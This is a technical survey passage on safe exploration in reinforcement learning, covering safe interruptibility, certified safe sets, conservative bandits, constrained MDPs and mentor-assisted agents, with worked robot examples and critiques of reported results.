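Suppose the robot's usual route passes a junction where going on is worth 0.9 and turning back is worth 0.5. A guard makes the robot turn back half the time. SARSA learns from the action that actually follows, so with γ = 0.9 it values the step to the junction at

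$$0.9 \times (0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.63$$

Q-learning uses the best next action, so it values the same step at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If a detour around the guard is worth 0.7, SARSA will learn to take it and Q-learning won't.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning keeps its guarantee under interruptions in finite communicating MDPs. Ordinary SARSA loses its guarantee, but a simple modification restores it. They also showed that even idealised agents designed for all deterministic computable environments can have this property. The interruptions must leave enough opportunities for exploration. If a guard turns a robot back at a junction every time, the robot never learns what lies beyond it, just as if the designer had removed the action.

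### Being able to return

When nobody can list the dangerous actions in advance, a natural requirement is that the agent avoid states from which it might be unable to return. Moldovan and Abbeel adopted this requirement in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Their agent has beliefs about which transitions are possible. It may follow a plan only if, according to those beliefs, the probability that it could return is at least a threshold the designer chooses.

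If the designer requires a 99% chance that the robot can return, and the robot estimates a 5% chance that a door will lock behind it, the robot must stay out. If inspecting similar doors lowers its estimate to 0.5%, it may go in. Moldovan and Abbeel showed that finding the best plan under this requirement is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They proposed an efficient algorithm that meets the requirement but may explore less well than the best permitted plan.

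The agent's beliefs about doors it has never used have to be right. Small risks also add up. If each trip carries an independent 1% risk of getting stuck, the chance of getting stuck within 100 trips is about 63%. Being able to return is also not enough to make a trip safe, because a robot can knock someone over and still find its way home.

### Certifying one stretch at a time

SafeOpt and SafeMDP also use measurements of safety itself, such as the steepness of the ground under a rover. Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015, and Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced SafeMDP in 2016. Both assume that safety is measured by an unknown function *g*, which must stay at or above a threshold *h*, and that at least one starting point is known to be safe.

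The two algorithms estimate *g* with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for every point and is less certain further from the measurements. As Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) explain in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, SafeOpt can test any setting it has certified, whatever it tested before. An agent in an MDP has to travel to the next state, so SafeMDP must also find a safe way there and back. The procedure is roughly as follows:

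1. Use the measurements so far to calculate a lower bound $l(s)$ and an upper bound $u(s)$ on the safety of each state.
2. Certify a state *s* if the lower bound at some state *s′* already certified is high enough to allow for the distance between them: $l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$. The smoothness bound *L* is the most that safety can change per unit of distance.
3. Keep only the states that the agent can reach and leave again through certified states.
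4. Among the states from which it might extend this set, go to the one where the gap between the two bounds is largest.
5. Measure safety there and repeat.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor, starting at position 0. Safety changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and must not fall below 0. The robot measures safety exactly at its current position. A reading of 3 at position 0 certifies positions up to 3, since safety can fall by at most 3 over that distance. The robot moves to position 3 and reads 2, which certifies positions up to 5. It then moves to position 5 and reads 0.5, which certifies positions up to 5.5.

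If safety continues to fall evenly and reaches 0 at position 6, the robot measures a safety of 0.25 at position 5.5 and can go on to 5.75. After measuring again there, it can go on to 5.875. Each further measurement lets it move closer to position 6, but never past it.

Suppose the corridor is unsafe between positions 6 and 8, but beyond 8 it is safe again and offers far more reward. The robot will never find the region beyond 8. A reading of *v* certifies only positions within a distance of *v*, and if the smoothness bound is correct, all of those positions are safe, so no reading taken before the unsafe stretch can certify a position beyond it. On open ground the robot might find a way around, but only if a continuous safe path exists.

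The robot's options can shrink further if it must also be able to reach a position safely and leave it again. If position 4 has a drop that the robot can descend but not climb, the robot may be able to certify from above that position 5 is safe and still not be allowed to go there, because it couldn't get back.

### Near-optimal within the reachable region

The safely reachable set begins with the states known to be safe. It then grows to include every state that sufficiently accurate measurements inside the set could certify as safe, provided that the agent can reach that state and get back. This step repeats until no more states can be added. SafeMDP guarantees that, with high probability over the whole run, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores this set to the chosen accuracy.

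A later algorithm, SNO-MDP, adds a guarantee about reward, and Murali and colleagues prove a similar one for their own algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP. After a finite exploration phase, with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy satisfies

$$V_\pi(s) \ge V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) - \frac{2\bar\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ is the value of the best policy restricted to the safe space that the agent can reach, and $\bar\beta$ is the accuracy at which exploration stops. If the best work in the robot's part of the corridor earns 0.5 per step and work beyond the gap earns 1, a policy that earns 0.5 forever meets this guarantee in full.

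The guarantee can be loose even inside the region. Murali and colleagues' experiments use γ = 0.99 and settings that require $\bar\beta$ to exceed 0.08. With $\bar\beta$ = 0.1, the policy may fall short by 20, while the highest possible value is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. On a 20 by 20 grid, their formulas then require about 97 measurements per cell. If the longest trip takes 38 moves, the exploration phase could take up to about 1.5 million moves. They point out that real runs should finish sooner because each measurement also provides information about neighbouring cells.

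CoLSafe-MDP is designed to reduce computation. The time needed for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSafe-MDP instead estimates safety in each cell with a weighted average of nearby measurements. It stores running totals for each cell, and a new measurement changes only the totals within a fixed radius, so the time per update stays constant.

With this averaging, the error margin never falls below the smoothness bound times the radius. In the corridor, averaging over a radius of 0.5 would leave a margin of at least 0.5, so the robot would stop expanding its safe set near position 5, although the corridor is safe up to position 6.

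Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, with SNO-MDP on terrain data from Mars, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. CoLSafe-MDP took 0.79 seconds of computing time to explore, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP. CoLSafe-MDP never entered an unsafe state, while SNO-MDP did so once.

The comparison of how much terrain each algorithm certified is less reliable. Murali and colleagues report 1,979 certified states for their algorithm and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the 40-by-40 grid they describe has only 1,600 cells. The version of SNO-MDP they used also stops expanding the certified region early when its best policy leads back into that region, so it was not meant to certify as much terrain as possible.

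### Getting the smoothness bound right

Certification is reliable only if the smoothness bound holds. If safety in the corridor can fall by 2 per unit of distance, a reading of 0.5 at position 5 guarantees safety only up to 5.25. A robot that assumes a bound of 1 would continue to 5.5, where safety could be −0.5.

A bound that is too high keeps the robot safe but can stop it early. Suppose the robot can stand only at whole-number positions, and safety falls evenly between the readings of 3, 2 and 0.5. The robot gets as far as position 5 with the correct bound of 1, position 4 with a bound of 2, and position 1 with a bound of 3.

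Yang and colleagues found a much sharper drop when the agent also has to learn how its actions change its state. Their agent starts with a rough model that lists several possible next states for each action. It may take an action only if every listed outcome leaves it with another permitted action. A shield computes the same condition from a fixed model. The permitted state-action pairs form the "feasible zone". By exploring this zone, the agent rules out some outcomes of actions outside it, which can make the zone larger.

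The process ends when data from the zone can't improve the model enough to extend the zone. Yang and colleagues call this the equilibrium of safe exploration. They prove that the zone never shrinks and that, with finitely many states and actions, their procedure reaches the equilibrium in finitely many rounds. They also prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it reduce uncertainty about what lies outside. This requires smoothness or a similar assumption.

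The zone at equilibrium may be smaller than the zone an agent could use if it knew the environment perfectly. It probably excludes separate safe regions, because exploration normally expands from the edge of the region where it began. The agent could explore another region only if someone started it there.

In one experiment, the agent controlled an object's position and speed on a line by accelerating or braking. The true smoothness constant was 1.73. Yang and colleagues varied the assumed bound and measured how much of the true feasible zone the agent found:

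| Assumed bound | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 10% did not harm the result, but one of 16% stopped exploration almost at once. The size of the region where the agent knew the exact dynamics at the start had a similar effect. With no such region, the agent found 0.04% of the true zone. With a small one it found 0.44%, and with a slightly larger one it found all of it.

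In a pendulum task, the agent found only 52% of the true zone under the standard settings. Yang and colleagues give two possible reasons. Safe exploration may be unable to reach more of the zone, or their algorithm may have stopped too early. Finding every outcome that the smoothness bound rules out is computationally intractable, so they use a faster test that can leave some impossible outcomes in the model, which makes the agent more cautious without making it less safe.

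When the true smoothness constant is unknown, Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate and lowering it gradually until the agent finds a zone of reasonable size, but never below the true value. They also suggest estimating the constant statistically from earlier data. But data collected only on safe ground can miss the steepest places. A rover that has measured a thousand gentle slopes may estimate a low constant and become less cautious, even if there is a cliff just beyond the ground it has measured.

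## Exploring under a limit on harm or lost reward

A certified safe set keeps a robot out of dangerous places altogether. Such a rule would be too strict for late parcels or scratched door frames, because a few of these may be acceptable if they help the robot find a better route. The designer can instead limit the total reward the robot loses while learning or the total harm it causes.

### Paying for exploration with past earnings

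*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company whose website brings in steady revenue. Its manager suspects that a different design would earn more, but the company can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any time. The current design is a baseline policy, which is a policy known in advance to be acceptable that the agent can fall back on.

Suppose the baseline earns $\mu_0$ per play on average, and the agent may lose at most a share α of this. The rule is then

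$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $\mu_{a_s}$ is the average reward of the option played at step *s*. The left side minus the right side is the agent's budget. Each baseline play adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and each play of an option that pays nothing removes $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$.

Suppose a delivery by lift earns a reward of 1 and α is 0.1. Each lift delivery adds 0.1 to the robot's budget and each failed attempt at the stairs subtracts 0.9, so 90 lift deliveries allow 10 attempts. If all 10 fail, the robot has earned 90 where the baseline would have earned 100, which is exactly the required share. If α were 0.01, the robot could lose only 1% of the baseline's reward and would need 99 lift deliveries for each attempt.

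These rates apply when the learner assumes the stairs give the lowest possible reward. Once the data show that the stairs give at least 0.8 on average, an attempt uses at most 0.1 of the budget, which a single lift delivery restores. If the stairs average more than 0.9, using them adds to the budget.

Wu and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called Conservative UCB. Ordinary UCB ("upper confidence bound") plays the option with the highest plausible average reward. Conservative UCB first calculates the lowest plausible value of the budget after that play, and plays the baseline instead if this value is negative. With *K* alternatives to the baseline, its regret over *n* plays is at most of order

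$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where *L* is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the usual regret of UCB, and the second is the price of the restriction. With four alternatives, $\mu_0$ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the second term is 80*L*, and lowering α to 0.01 raises it to 800*L*. Because this term hardly grows with time, it eventually matters less than the first. Ignoring *L*, the first term overtakes it after 1,600 plays if α is 0.1 and after 160,000 if α is 0.01.

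A simpler plan is to play only the baseline until the budget can cover all the losses that UCB might cause, then run UCB. This multiplies the main term of the bound by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or 20 in the example with α = 0.1. Wu and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that respects the limit has a worst-case loss of at least order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, even if the limit applies only to the final total.

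The limit delays exploration but doesn't end it. Over a million deliveries, the limit allows the robot 100,000 attempts at the stairs even if all of them fail, and this allowance keeps growing. An agent whose exploration gradually fades might make only a few random choices in that time, so the limit would soon stop affecting it. The agent's learning rule still determines whether it explores forever. If the designer fixes the accepted probability of error, Conservative UCB eventually stops trying any option that it has confidently ruled out.

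### Why the baseline may not restore the budget

In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) extended the idea from bandits to MDPs. They had to deal with the fact that a bad action in an MDP can take the agent to a state where even the baseline policy earns little, whereas a bad play in a bandit problem doesn't affect what the baseline will earn next.

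The constraint compares the total expected reward of the policies the agent has followed with that of following the baseline from the start. If the agent's actual rewards always had to reach a set share of the baseline's actual rewards, even an optimal policy could violate the constraint through bad luck.

CUCRL2 adds a check to UCRL2. When UCRL2 proposes an optimistic policy, CUCRL2 calculates a pessimistic estimate of the total reward if the agent follows it, and uses the baseline policy instead if this estimate is too low. Regret still grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, as it does for UCRL2, but so does the bound on the number of baseline steps. By contrast, the algorithm in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) uses the baseline only a finite number of times.

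Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on an inventory problem where the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Across 100 runs, CUCRL2 never broke the limit, while UCRL2 often did in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

The proof by Garcelon and colleagues assumes that the expected time to reach any state from any other is finite under every policy. This is much stricter than assuming a communicating MDP. It rules out the robot's building even without the shaft, because a robot that always takes the lift never reaches the top of the stairs. They leave open whether conservative exploration without resets requires this assumption. With episodes of fixed length, the problem is much closer to a bandit problem, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

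CUCRL2 also needs a model of the environment. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) does without one by reweighting the agent's earlier data to estimate whether a new policy would respect the limit. The paper proves a regret bound for continuous tasks with fixed-length episodes and shows that, with high probability, the agent never breaks the limit.

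A limit set as a percentage of the baseline's reward allows a large total loss over a long period, since 10% over a million steps equals the reward from 100,000 baseline steps. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) gives an algorithm whose expected total loss relative to the baseline grows only logarithmically. It applies to semi-bandits, where the learner chooses several items at once and sees the reward from each. The result requires a baseline that varies its choices enough to cover the available items, so that the learner collects useful data even while following it.

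### Counting harm separately from reward

A robot that bumps into people may still deliver quickly. A constrained MDP keeps the two matters apart by giving each action a cost as well as a reward. The agent should maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit τ:

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \tau$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ are the expected total reward and cost of an episode under policy π. The best policy may have to choose between actions at random. Suppose taking the lift earns 0.6 and harms nobody, while taking the stairs earns 1 but the robot bumps into somebody on 40% of its climbs. If the limit is an average of one bump per ten deliveries, the robot should take the stairs with probability 1/4, which earns 0.7 on average.

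Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, measure learning by regret and by accumulated violation. Over *K* episodes, these are

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi_k)\right]$$

$$\text{Violation}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\; V_c(\pi_k) - \tau\}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode *k*, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy that respects the limit. Regret alone would be misleading, because an agent can earn more than $\pi^*$ by breaking the limit.

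OptCMDP, an optimistic algorithm that Efroni and colleagues based on UCRL2, assumes the lowest plausible cost and a favourable reward for every action. This ensures that it never wrongly excludes the best policy, but it means the agent treats an untested action as harmless until the data show otherwise.

The staircase example shows how long the violations last. Suppose, ignoring constants, that the robot's lowest plausible estimate of the harm is $0.4 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ after *n* climbs. For about the first dozen deliveries, this estimate is low enough for the robot to take the stairs every time, so it causes four times the permitted harm. After 100 climbs the estimate is 0.3, so the robot takes the stairs a third of the time and causes an expected harm of 0.133. After 10,000 climbs the expected harm is about 0.103, and it keeps falling towards the limit of 0.1 without ever reaching it.

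For *S* states, *A* actions and *K* episodes of *H* steps, OptCMDP's regret and violation are both at most of order $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, apart from logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with *K*. The bound on the average violation per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) extends this kind of result to uncertain limits. When the agent uses an optimistic estimate of the limit, regret and violation both grow sublinearly with time.

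OptCMDP needs a lot of computation in large tasks. Efroni and colleagues also study faster methods that penalize harm, raising the penalty after the agent's estimate of harm exceeds the limit and lowering it when the estimate falls below. For these methods, they could bound only the signed sum of $V_c(\pi_k)-\tau$, in which a harmless episode cancels an earlier violation.

### A safe policy with room to spare

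To avoid violations from the start, an agent can be optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. It then needs a policy it can safely follow before it has any data. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a safe policy $\pi_0$ with a known expected cost $c_0$ below the limit $\tau$. The difference $\tau - c_0$ is the room available for exploration.

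In the robot's case, the lift causes no harm, so the room under the limit is 0.1. The robot knows nothing about the stairs at first and has to assume that every climb ends in a bump. It can still take them with probability 0.1, because its expected harm is then at most 0.1. Suppose that after *n* climbs, its highest plausible estimate of the chance of a bump is $0.4 + 1/\sqrt{n}$. After 100 climbs this is 0.5, and the robot can take the stairs a fifth of the time. With more data, that share rises towards a quarter, the most the limit allows.

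If the lift caused harm of 0.09, the robot could initially take the stairs only once in 91 deliveries. If the lift caused harm of 0.1, the robot could never take the stairs, because even one trip might put it over the limit.

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP, does the same for whole policies:

1. Estimate the costs and transition probabilities, and add a margin for uncertainty to each cost.
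2. Follow $\pi_0$ until its own pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and τ.
3. From then on, consider every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most τ, and follow the one with the highest optimistic reward.

The best policy may at first look too dangerous, so OptPess-LP adds an extra-large bonus to uncertain rewards. This bonus grows as the room under the limit shrinks. A mixture of $\pi_0$ and the best policy is already permitted, and the bonus makes this mixture look at least as rewarding as the best policy really is. The agent therefore has a reason to try policies that reduce its uncertainty.

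With high probability, no policy that OptPess-LP follows has an expected cost above the limit. The main term of its regret bound is

$$\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}$$

Compared with OptCMDP, zero violation costs an extra factor of $H/(\tau-c_0)$. The agent may also have to spend up to about $H^4S^3A/(\tau-c_0)^2$ episodes on $\pi_0$ alone if the room is at most 1. For a task with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, the bounds grow as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

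| Room, $\tau-c_0$ | Episodes on the safe policy alone | Episodes until the main term averages 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 million | 8 billion |
| 0.1 | 2 billion | 200 billion |
| 0.01 | 200 billion | 20 trillion |

These are worst-case upper limits, so a real agent may learn far sooner. The values in the last two columns scale with the inverse square of the room, so they increase as the room shrinks and become infinite when it reaches zero.

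If the designer knows that a policy with harm level $c_0$ exists but not which policy it is, the agent can't begin safely. Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm for this case, which penalizes harm and tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs. This bound depends on measuring violation as a signed sum, so that the margins in later episodes offset earlier violations.

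### Starting from a prior policy

A safe policy can come from a simulator or from old data. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with such a "prior policy" and learns to improve on it. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, can switch back to the prior policy mid-episode.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future harm if the agent takes that action and then follows the prior policy. With a limit of 1 and harm so far of 0.6, an estimate of 0.3 gives a total of 0.9, so the agent may take the action. An estimate of 0.5 gives 1.1, so the prior policy chooses the action instead. The agent can visit places that the prior policy would avoid, as long as the prior policy could still finish the episode within the limit.

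SOOPER trains new policies in a learned model of the environment. A simulated episode ends as soon as the safety check would hand control to the prior policy, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid these handovers when it can safely earn more. A bonus for uncertain actions leads it to collect data that expand the set of policies it can show to be safe.

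Wendl and colleagues contrast this with methods that first explore without regard to reward and pursue it only afterwards. They count among these the 2022 work of Bura and colleagues, which combines optimism and pessimism in small tabular problems. Such methods can perform very badly until the first phase ends. SOOPER pursues reward throughout, and its regret over *N* episodes is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. The bound is sublinear only if Γ grows slowly enough with *N*.

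The proof assumes that, from every state, the prior policy causes no more expected harm than the best permitted policy would. This is a strong assumption, because a policy trained in a simulator may be safe on its usual route but cause harm at the top of an unfamiliar staircase, where SOOPER might use it.

In simulated tasks where the environment differed from the one used to train the prior policy, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit. When trained on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward over five repetitions while respecting the limit. However, the practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and nothing guarantees that this estimate is large enough for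 the proof to apply.

### What a limit on averages permits

A policy can have zero recorded violation and still cause severe harm in some episodes, because the limit applies to expected harm. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each step can cause up to 1 unit of harm, and the limit is 0.1 per episode. A policy that causes no harm in 99% of episodes and the maximum of 10 in the other 1% has an expected harm of exactly 0.1, so it meets the limit. Over a thousand episodes, it causes the maximum harm about ten times.

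To keep the chance of a disaster below one in a million, the designer could give disasters more weight, counting each one as 1 and setting τ to one millionth. The room is then also at most one millionth, so a robot with no information about the stairs could take them with a probability of at most one in a million. Its first climb would come after about a million deliveries on average, and could still end in disaster. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk per climb is below one in a million would take about three million climbs without an accident.

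When harm is summed as signed differences from the limit, episodes below the limit can also cancel violations in other episodes. If the limit is 0.1 per episode and a robot causes a harm of 0.2 in each of 500 episodes and none in the next 500, the signed sum is zero, even though the later episodes do nothing for the people already harmed. Summing only the violations gives 50.

Some researchers apply the limit to each episode or action separately, so that good results in one cannot offset bad results in another. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the expected reward to stay close to the baseline's in every episode. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies a percentage limit to every action. Under such rules, 90 lift deliveries no longer offset ten attempts at the stairs.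 A limit on each episode's expected reward would still let the robot randomly choose the stairs with probability 0.1 for each delivery.

| Result | What stays within bounds | Can episodes or plays offset each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Garcelon and colleagues | Total expected reward so far | Yes, earlier gains pay for later losses |
| Efroni and colleagues, OptCMDP | Sum of violations, which may grow as $\sqrt{K}$ | No |
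| Efroni and colleagues, price on harm | Signed sum, which may grow as $\sqrt{K}$ | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, known safe policy | Expected harm in each episode | No |
| Liu and colleagues, unknown safe policy | Signed sum, below a constant | Yes |
| Wendl and colleagues | Expected harm in each episode | No |

None of the guarantees in the table rules out a rare disaster, because they all concern expected values. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead limits the loss in the rewards the agent actually receives. This works because its baseline always gives a known, constant reward, so the agent can build up its budget without risk. However, the method protects only what the reward measures, and a robot's rewards for deliveries may not reflect an injury.

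A rule about particular states, like the rules behind certified safe sets, addresses disasters more directly. Wendl and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Wachi and colleagues that keeps the agent in safe states with high probability but requires an emergency stop that works in any state. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to extend their own guarantee to particular states and how to learn from a single run without resets.

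## Asking a mentor instead of trying

If a robot has no safe policy to start from and cannot certify from a distance that the stairs are safe, it can still learn about them by letting a mentor decide whether to climb. The robot watches what the mentor does and adds the result to its data. Researchers have proved that an agent can learn this way in environments with traps while asking for help less and less often. Their proofs differ in what they require of the mentor and in how well the agent eventually does.

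### A mentor who is safe and sometimes right

In Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent can pass any decision to an advisor, who then acts in its place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2019), describes the result as a regret bound that requires neither episodes nor a trap-free environment. Kosoy assumes instead that the true environment is one of finitely many MDPs, each with finitely many states. The advisor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one.

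According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. Suppose the mentor takes the stairs, worth 0.81, on one delivery in 20 and otherwise takes the lift, worth 0.59. The robot has to delegate about 20 times before it sees the mentor take the stairs. Seeing this once shows that the stairs are safe, because this mentor never does anything unsafe. The robot can then try the stairs, learn that they are worth 0.81, and take them every time, which is much better than the mentor's average of 0.60.

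Kosoy's earlier work required more of the advisor. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents advice as a way to avoid both traps and "Bayesian paranoia", in which an agent avoids every untried action because it might be a trap. It also allows for "corrupt states", in which the advisor's choices stop being informative. But it requires the advisor to be more likely to choose the best action than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxes this, requiring only that the advisor avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes choose a nearly optimal one.

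The requirement that the mentor be safe is harder to relax. Suppose the staircase has a 1% chance of collapsing on each climb, and the mentor climbs it once without an accident. The robot now counts the stairs as safe and, because they are faster, takes them on every delivery. It has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 deliveries, compared with about 95% for a mentor who takes the stairs on one delivery in 20. An agent outperforms its mentor by taking some of the mentor's rare actions often, which multiplies any risk those actions carry.

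### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that an asymptotically optimal agent keeps trying dangerous things as long as they remain accessible. In the same paper, they propose Mentee, an idealised Bayesian agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee has beliefs about which computable environment it is in and which policy its mentor follows. At each step, it either takes the action with the highest expected reward under these beliefs or defers to the mentor.

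Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more. It measures information by how far its beliefs would move if the mentor acted for the next *m* steps, and defers with probability

$$\beta_t = \sum_{m \ge 1} \frac{1}{m(m+1)} \left[\frac{1}{m} \sum_{0 \le k < m} \min\left(1,\; \eta\, G_{m,k}/m\right)\right]$$

Here $G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, *k* steps ago, to gain from *m* steps of mentoring, and η controls how readily it defers. The index *k* never goes back past the first step. The weights 1/(*m*(*m* + 1)) add up to 1. Because the formula includes recent estimates as well as the current one, Mentee has a fixed minimum chance of completing a stretch of mentoring whose value comes from its last steps.

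The expected information from each new observation shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose an action succeeds with an unknown probability, and the agent initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first observation provides 0.28 bits of information on average. After five successes and five failures, another observation provides an average of 0.058 bits, and after 50 of each, 0.007 bits.

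Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If the probability of deferring kept returning to, say, 1%, Mentee would eventually gain more than that amount. They also prove that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds its mentor's. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy and its own would earn. If the mentor's policy were better, Mentee would adopt it. The proof requires a limit on how far ahead the agent looks, which a fixed discount factor provides.

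Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee applies only from the agent's current position, so even a robot at the bottom of a shaft satisfies it. Mentee explores safely, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that it might destroy itself at other times if its beliefs generalize badly.

In one experiment, an approximate version of Mentee acted in a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Other cells, at least five moves from the start, contained dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents (Inq, BayesExp and an agent using Thompson sampling), which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred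 to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points).

The three other agents had no mentor, so the experiment mainly shows how useful it is to have one who knows where the traps are. A fairer test of Mentee's rule for deferring would compare it with an agent that asked the same mentor at random on 7% of steps. The result does show that an agent can outperform a mentor who knows nothing about where the rewards are.

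A mentor could instead let the agent act and veto its dangerous choices. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this better if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less with the agent. They doubt that mentors can always do this in complex environments. A mentor may fail to see the danger when an agent begins a long and unfamiliar sequence of actions, even if the mentor would never carry out that sequence itself.

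### Ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe

Bayesian agents like Mentee have to update beliefs about every possible environment, which is impractical in complex settings. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study agents that don't do this. In their model, $\mu_t(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step *t* if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. The agent's chance of getting through all *T* steps is

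$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(s_t, a_t)$$

The agent never observes these probabilities. It learns only by asking what the mentor would do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, regret in the worst case approaches 1 as *T* grows, even with a mentor who is certain to be safe. So in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

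The proof uses many small risks. Suppose each parcel's size is a random number between 0 and 1, and the robot can carry it in either of two ways. The proof divides the range of sizes into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one way is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the safe way varies between sections without any pattern. The danger is greatest in the middle of a section, at 1 in 20,000, and falls to zero at the edges, so a wrong choice carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000.

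If the robot makes a million deliveries and asks 1,000 questions, it gets answers for at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it chooses wrongly on at least about 450,000 deliveries. If the robot could continue after each catastrophe, the expected number would be 450,000/40,000, or 11.25. Its chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 77,000, although the risk on any single delivery is at most 1 in 20,000.

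The number of sections has to suit the number of questions. With 1,000 sections, the robot could ask about each one. With a million, there would be as many wrong guesses, but each would carry so little risk that the robot would survive about 88% of the time.

### Learnable mentors and similar situations

The agent can do better under two assumptions. Plaut and colleagues call one of them local generalization. If the mentor's action in situation *s′* is safe there, it must be nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar situation *s*:

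$$\left|\mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s-s' \rVert$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $\lVert s-s' \rVert$ is the distance between the two situations, each described by a list of *n* numbers. The constant *L* plays the same role as the smoothness bound in SafeMDP, but this agent doesn't need to know it. Suppose *L* is 0.001 per kilogram, and the mentor took the stairs with a 5-kilogram parcel. The risk of taking the stairs with a 5.2-kilogram parcel is then at most 0.0002 higher than the risk of what the mentor would do with that parcel.

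The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. Suppose the mentor always takes the stairs with parcels below a certain weight and the lift with heavier ones. Each answer narrows the range in which this weight limit can lie. A standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which policies from the class can produce every combination of choices. For weight limits it is 1, because any single parcel goes by stairs under some limit and by lift under another, but no limit sends the lighter of two parcels by lift and the heavier by stairs.

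Neither assumption is enough by itself. Local generalization holds in the example with 10,000 sections, since the danger there changes gradually. But the VC dimension is 10,000, because the mentor's choice in one section reveals nothing about the others, and in the proof the number of sections grows with *T*. If the policy class is simple but similar situations can carry very different risks, a single mistake can be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that avoiding catastrophe is again impossible in general.

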